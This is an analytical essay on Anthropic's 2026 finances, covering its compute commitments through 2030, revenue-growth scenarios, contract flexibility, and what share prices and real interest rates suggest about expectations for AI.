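Two developments expected soon could move Anthropic's share price without any change in its revenue. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will join the Nasdaq 100 index, in which case funds that track the index would have to buy its shares. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, points to sales by insiders and the end of lock-ups, which temporarily bar existing shareholders from selling after a listing. But investors know about both developments in advance, so today's price may already reflect them.

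## What each kind of forecast can tell a strategist

Anthropic's shares rose 62% in less than two weeks after their low in late November, while the amount it had agreed to pay for computing power stayed the same. The company needs a revenue forecast to decide how much more computing power to order. Its valuation matters mainly if revenue falls short and investors have to cover the difference.

### A laboratory buying computing power

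Data centres take one to two years to build, so an AI developer has to order computing power for 2027 before it knows what it will earn in 2026. In December 2025 Dario Amodei called this a "real dilemma" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending*, 2025). Anthropic loses customers to competitors if it buys too little and may go bankrupt if it buys too much. He told Sources that he didn't know whether revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the following year (*Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*).

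In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he didn't buy more computing power if human-level AI was close. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached about $10 billion. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of computing power and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter of that spending, if it grew fivefold a year, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

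Amodei's answer is to buy only what Anthropic could afford in a 10th-percentile scenario, one so poor that he expects to do better nine times out of ten. Economists have a standard rule for choices like this, known as the newsvendor problem after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller should keep ordering until:

chance that the last unit goes unused = cost of a shortage / (cost of a shortage + cost of a surplus)

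The costs of a shortage and a surplus are both measured per unit of computing. In mid-2026 Anthropic earned about $2 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, so each dollar's worth it lacked cost it about $1 of profit, and each dollar's worth it left unused would have wasted $1. When the two costs are equal, the rule recommends ordering enough for the median forecast. Ordering for the 10th percentile makes sense only if a surplus unit costs nine times as much as a missing one. The risk of bankruptcy could make a surplus that costly, because shareholders would lose the whole company, not just the price of some idle chips.

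Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion by the end of October, far above even the $50 billion, and the company ran short of computing power. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that in the September quarter it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Computing costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. If they had stayed at 48 cents, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less that quarter. This is a rough estimate of what ordering too little cost, and it leaves out any customers who went elsewhere. It is still small compared with the cost of ordering far too much.

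### What Anthropic owes by 2030

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the first year and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year over four and a quarter years, compared with a run rate of $81 billion. The rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

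The table assumes that revenue starts from a pace of $81 billion a year on 1 October 2026, which is slightly too generous.

| Revenue growth | Total revenue to end of 2030 | Commitments as a share of revenue | Run rate at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $344 billion | 131% | $81 billion |
| 25% a year | $574 billion | 79% | $209 billion |
| Doubling every year | $2.1 trillion | 21% | $1.5 trillion |

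If revenue stays flat, it will fall $107 billion short of the commitments before Anthropic pays any other costs, including staff. Those other costs were about $5.7 billion in the September quarter, excluding a charge for matching donations, and at that rate would total $96 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the listing raised almost $120 billion more. Anthropic could therefore just survive until 2031 with flat revenue, but it would have spent most of its cash and would still owe another $449 billion.

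Revenue has to grow by about 13% a year just to equal the commitments. Growth of 41% a year would keep the commitments at 58% of revenue, the share spent on computing in the September quarter. Investors' first-day price implied growth of 25% a year, assuming a 25% profit margin. At that growth rate, the margin could not reach 25% before 2031, because computing alone would take 79% of revenue. Investors who paid that price need faster growth in the early years, cheaper contracts or a much higher margin later.

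If revenue doubles every year, Anthropic has ordered too little computing. If computing costs about half of revenue, the company would spend more than $1 trillion on it by the end of 2030, more than twice what it has ordered. It would have to buy the rest, perhaps at short-term prices again.

### How much of the bill can change

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as the suppliers deliver that capacity, so construction delays would postpone the bills, but weak demand would not release it from the contracts. Anthropic can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

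About $213.8 billion of the total is less certain, because one side may have a right to end the contract, or the supplier may still need financing, buildings or permits. The remaining three-quarters or so is firm. Reuters reported a similar share in September, when the plan was smaller. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carried the Reuters estimate that about 80% of the plan was either impossible for Anthropic to cancel or payable regardless of use. Only $4.3 billion of the uncertain part falls due in the first year, so avoiding those payments would be little help if revenue dropped in 2027.

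Anthropic's most flexible contracts are with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and could cost $3.1 billion a month. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI could also take the capacity away when demand is strong.

Anthropic can also postpone some payments, with interest. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the chip designer Broadcom offers up to $42 billion of notes to cover chip rent. The 9% interest compounds instead of being due in cash, so deferring $10 billion for five years would add $5.4 billion. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but Zinner notes that Google can defer funding tied to revenue targets. If revenue falls short, Anthropic could therefore lose some of its financing just when it needs the money.

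A cheaper way to stay flexible is to buy each part of a data centre as late as possible. Under the Anthropic Direct programme, partners build and run dedicated data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips. Anthropic secures the space early but waits to commit to chips until it knows more about its needs. The leases it has already signed under the programme will cost $125.2 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Power is harder to postpone. Global Data Center Hub (2026) found in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases.

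Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. Kahn reports that in June 2026 they had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, roughly 15% of what Anthropic must pay suppliers in the year from October. The company now offers lower prices to customers who accept minimum spending over several years. Such contracts would make its revenue easier to forecast but reduce its margin.

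### Governments and central banks

A government that plans power lines needs a forecast of installed computing power five or ten years ahead. A forecast of capex is a poor substitute, because spending also rises when chips become more expensive.

Underestimating demand leads to shortages and higher electricity bills, while overestimating it leaves other customers paying for lines that nobody uses. Planners should also watch for double counting, which made the railway promoters' combined estimates far too high. For example, a developer who asks to connect one planned data centre at three possible sites will use power at only one of them.

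For labour policy, the Census Bureau's survey shows which industries expect to use AI in the next six months, while AI companies' revenue is a better guide to how heavily customers use it. Neither predicts employment, because a software company that triples its spending on AI might employ fewer programmers or win enough new work to hire more.

Central banks worry about valuations because a large fall can hurt lenders and reduce household spending. If households cut annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, a $1 trillion loss lowers spending by $30 billion a year, or about 0.1% of US output. The damage would be worse if the owners of data centres had borrowed heavily and could not repay.

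Wildeford's *AI is probably not a bubble* lists the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) among those who call AI a bubble, but their own warnings were more careful. In October 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. In December it described US share valuations as close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter lending, would cut global growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

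Neither institution said when a fall would come. US shares reached a record in October 2026, a year after the Bank's first warning, so an investor who sold in response would have missed a further rise. But the warnings were meant for uses that don't require a date. A bank supervisor, for example, can assume that AI shares halve, work out which lenders would fail, and make those lenders hold more capital.

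### Researchers and funders

People who study the pace and safety of AI can use revenue as evidence that the technology is useful because, unlike a test score, it reflects what people will pay to use the models. You and Bye point out that customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic almost $10 billion a month by August 2026. They argue that if revenue passes $300 billion a year in 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models then stop improving, because existing uses will keep spreading.

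Revenue is a less reliable guide to what the models can do. Anthropic's growth slowed in the September quarter, and Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers disliking several of its models and being concerned about how long it stored their data. A slow quarter at one company may only mean that customers preferred a rival. Revenue also includes money from harmful uses. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion.

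You and Bye also describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which produces better AI. Suppose a company always spends the same share of its revenue on computing, and 1% more computing raises its later revenue by 0.5%. If it loses 10% of its revenue, it buys 10% less computing, which lowers its revenue by about another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Revenue ends up 19% lower. These numbers are invented, and the true strength of the loop is unknown. If 1% more computing raised revenue by more than 1%, each round of growth would be larger than the last until something else, such as electricity, ran short.

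Valuations affect the pace of AI because investors can also pay for computing. According to Zinner, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025, so investors had to cover at least half of the cost. A year later, computing cost 55% of revenue. A fall in Anthropic's share price would therefore do less immediate harm now than in 2025, although its plans for later years still depend on suppliers that borrow money.

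### Would a crash slow AI down?

The argument that it would depends mainly on this borrowing. Anthropic warns investors that some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips, and that without it they may deliver capacity late, at a higher price or not at all. Servers make up most of the cost of a data centre and are the easiest part to cancel, because they are installed last. A crash in 2027 could therefore have little effect on the computing power installed that year but a large effect on the amount installed in 2028.

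In late 2025, Wildeford thought a milder outcome was more likely, giving a 55% chance that OpenAI would renegotiate its deals and raise money on worse terms while AI kept improving. Existing chips would keep running, and companies with cash could buy computing power cheaply from those that failed. Internet traffic similarly kept roughly doubling each year after the telecoms crash began.

The comparison with the internet is only partly reassuring. Internet traffic could grow for years because carriers had already laid far more fibre than they needed, but a developer that wants to train a much larger model needs more chips than it has now. Suppose the computing used for training would have grown fourfold a year, but a crash cuts this to twofold for two years. After two years, training runs would be four times larger instead of 16 times larger, so the slump would set them back by one year, even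 if better algorithms made up none of the difference.

AI may also speed up its own development without much help from investors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI carry out AI research, which the company presents as necessary to keep up with its rivals. If the plan works, each chip will produce more progress, though the AI doing the research will also use computing power. So a crash would probably delay AI by between a few months and two years, and a funder who expects a crash to end the need for safety research would be taking a large risk.

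A crash would also reduce the money available for that research, because many potential donors hold AI shares. Two charities own shares in Anthropic, and the company recorded $2.0 billion of donation-matching charges in the September quarter. A charity that held 100 million Anthropic shares and gave away $2 billion a year could keep giving at that rate for 3.7 years at the late-November low of $73.85, or for six years at the early-December close of $119.68. The safety research it funds needs steady salaries for several years, so the charity should sell enough shares to cover the grants it has already promised.

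### What interest rates reveal about expectations of AI

Funders would also like to know what investors believe about AI in the long run. Share prices are a confusing guide, because fast growth raises both future profits and the return that investors require. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates instead, meaning rates after inflation, in an argument they first published in 2023. It starts from a standard rule in economics:

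real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + γ × expected growth

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or dead by then. In both cases, borrowers must offer a higher rate to attract savings. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If AI raises expected growth to 10%, the rate is 11%. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 5% chance each year that AI will kill everyone, the rate is 8%.

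Share prices need not move in the same example, because they depend on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. That gap is one percentage point both before the change (3% − 2%) and after it (11% − 10%). This ignores the reward for risk, but it shows why a rise in expected growth could show up in bonds but not in shares.

Long-term real rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument, so they concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy or destroy humanity within about 30 years. They also showed that real rates have tended to be higher in countries with faster expected growth, as the rule predicts.

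One objection is that people who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which would push rates down. The gains might also go to a small number of owners, so average growth would be a poor guide to how rich the typical saver expects to become. And most bond investors may not have thought about the question. Chow and his co-authors reply that anyone who disagrees with the market can profit by betting that rates will rise, but such a bet could lose money for years and would be worthless if the disaster happened.

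Interest rates also change for reasons unrelated to long-term expectations of AI, such as government borrowing and central-bank policy. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 5% in early December 2026, but that includes expected inflation, and part of the rest may reflect heavy borrowing to build data centres. A moderate rise in rates is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation. A real rate above 8% on long-term bonds would be hard to explain unless investors expected something dramatic.

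### Planning with both

A strategist should forecast revenue, users and computing power as wide ranges. Outsiders' forecasts of AI revenue about a year ahead had log errors of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, or a factor of 1.6 to 2. A planner whose central forecast for next year is $150 billion should therefore consider anything from $75 billion to $300 billion. Nearly all past errors were underestimates, but OpenAI's almost flat revenue in the autumn of 2026 is a good reason to take the lower half of the range seriously.

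The end of the range to plan for depends on the decision. A laboratory signing contracts that it can't cancel should plan for the low end and look for cheap options to expand in case the high end proves right. A grid planner might apply early for permits to meet high demand, since permits take a long time to get but cost little, and wait for firm contracts from data centres before buying transformers.

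For valuations, scenarios are more useful than a forecast range, because a realistic range would include both a doubling and a crash. A laboratory that expects to raise money in 2028 could ask what it would do if AI shares halved next month and stayed at that level for three years. It may find that it needs another year of cash, or that it should raise money now while investors are willing. Nvidia's valuation fell by 47% in just over six weeks, so a laboratory that waited for a fall to begin would have little time to make these arrangements.
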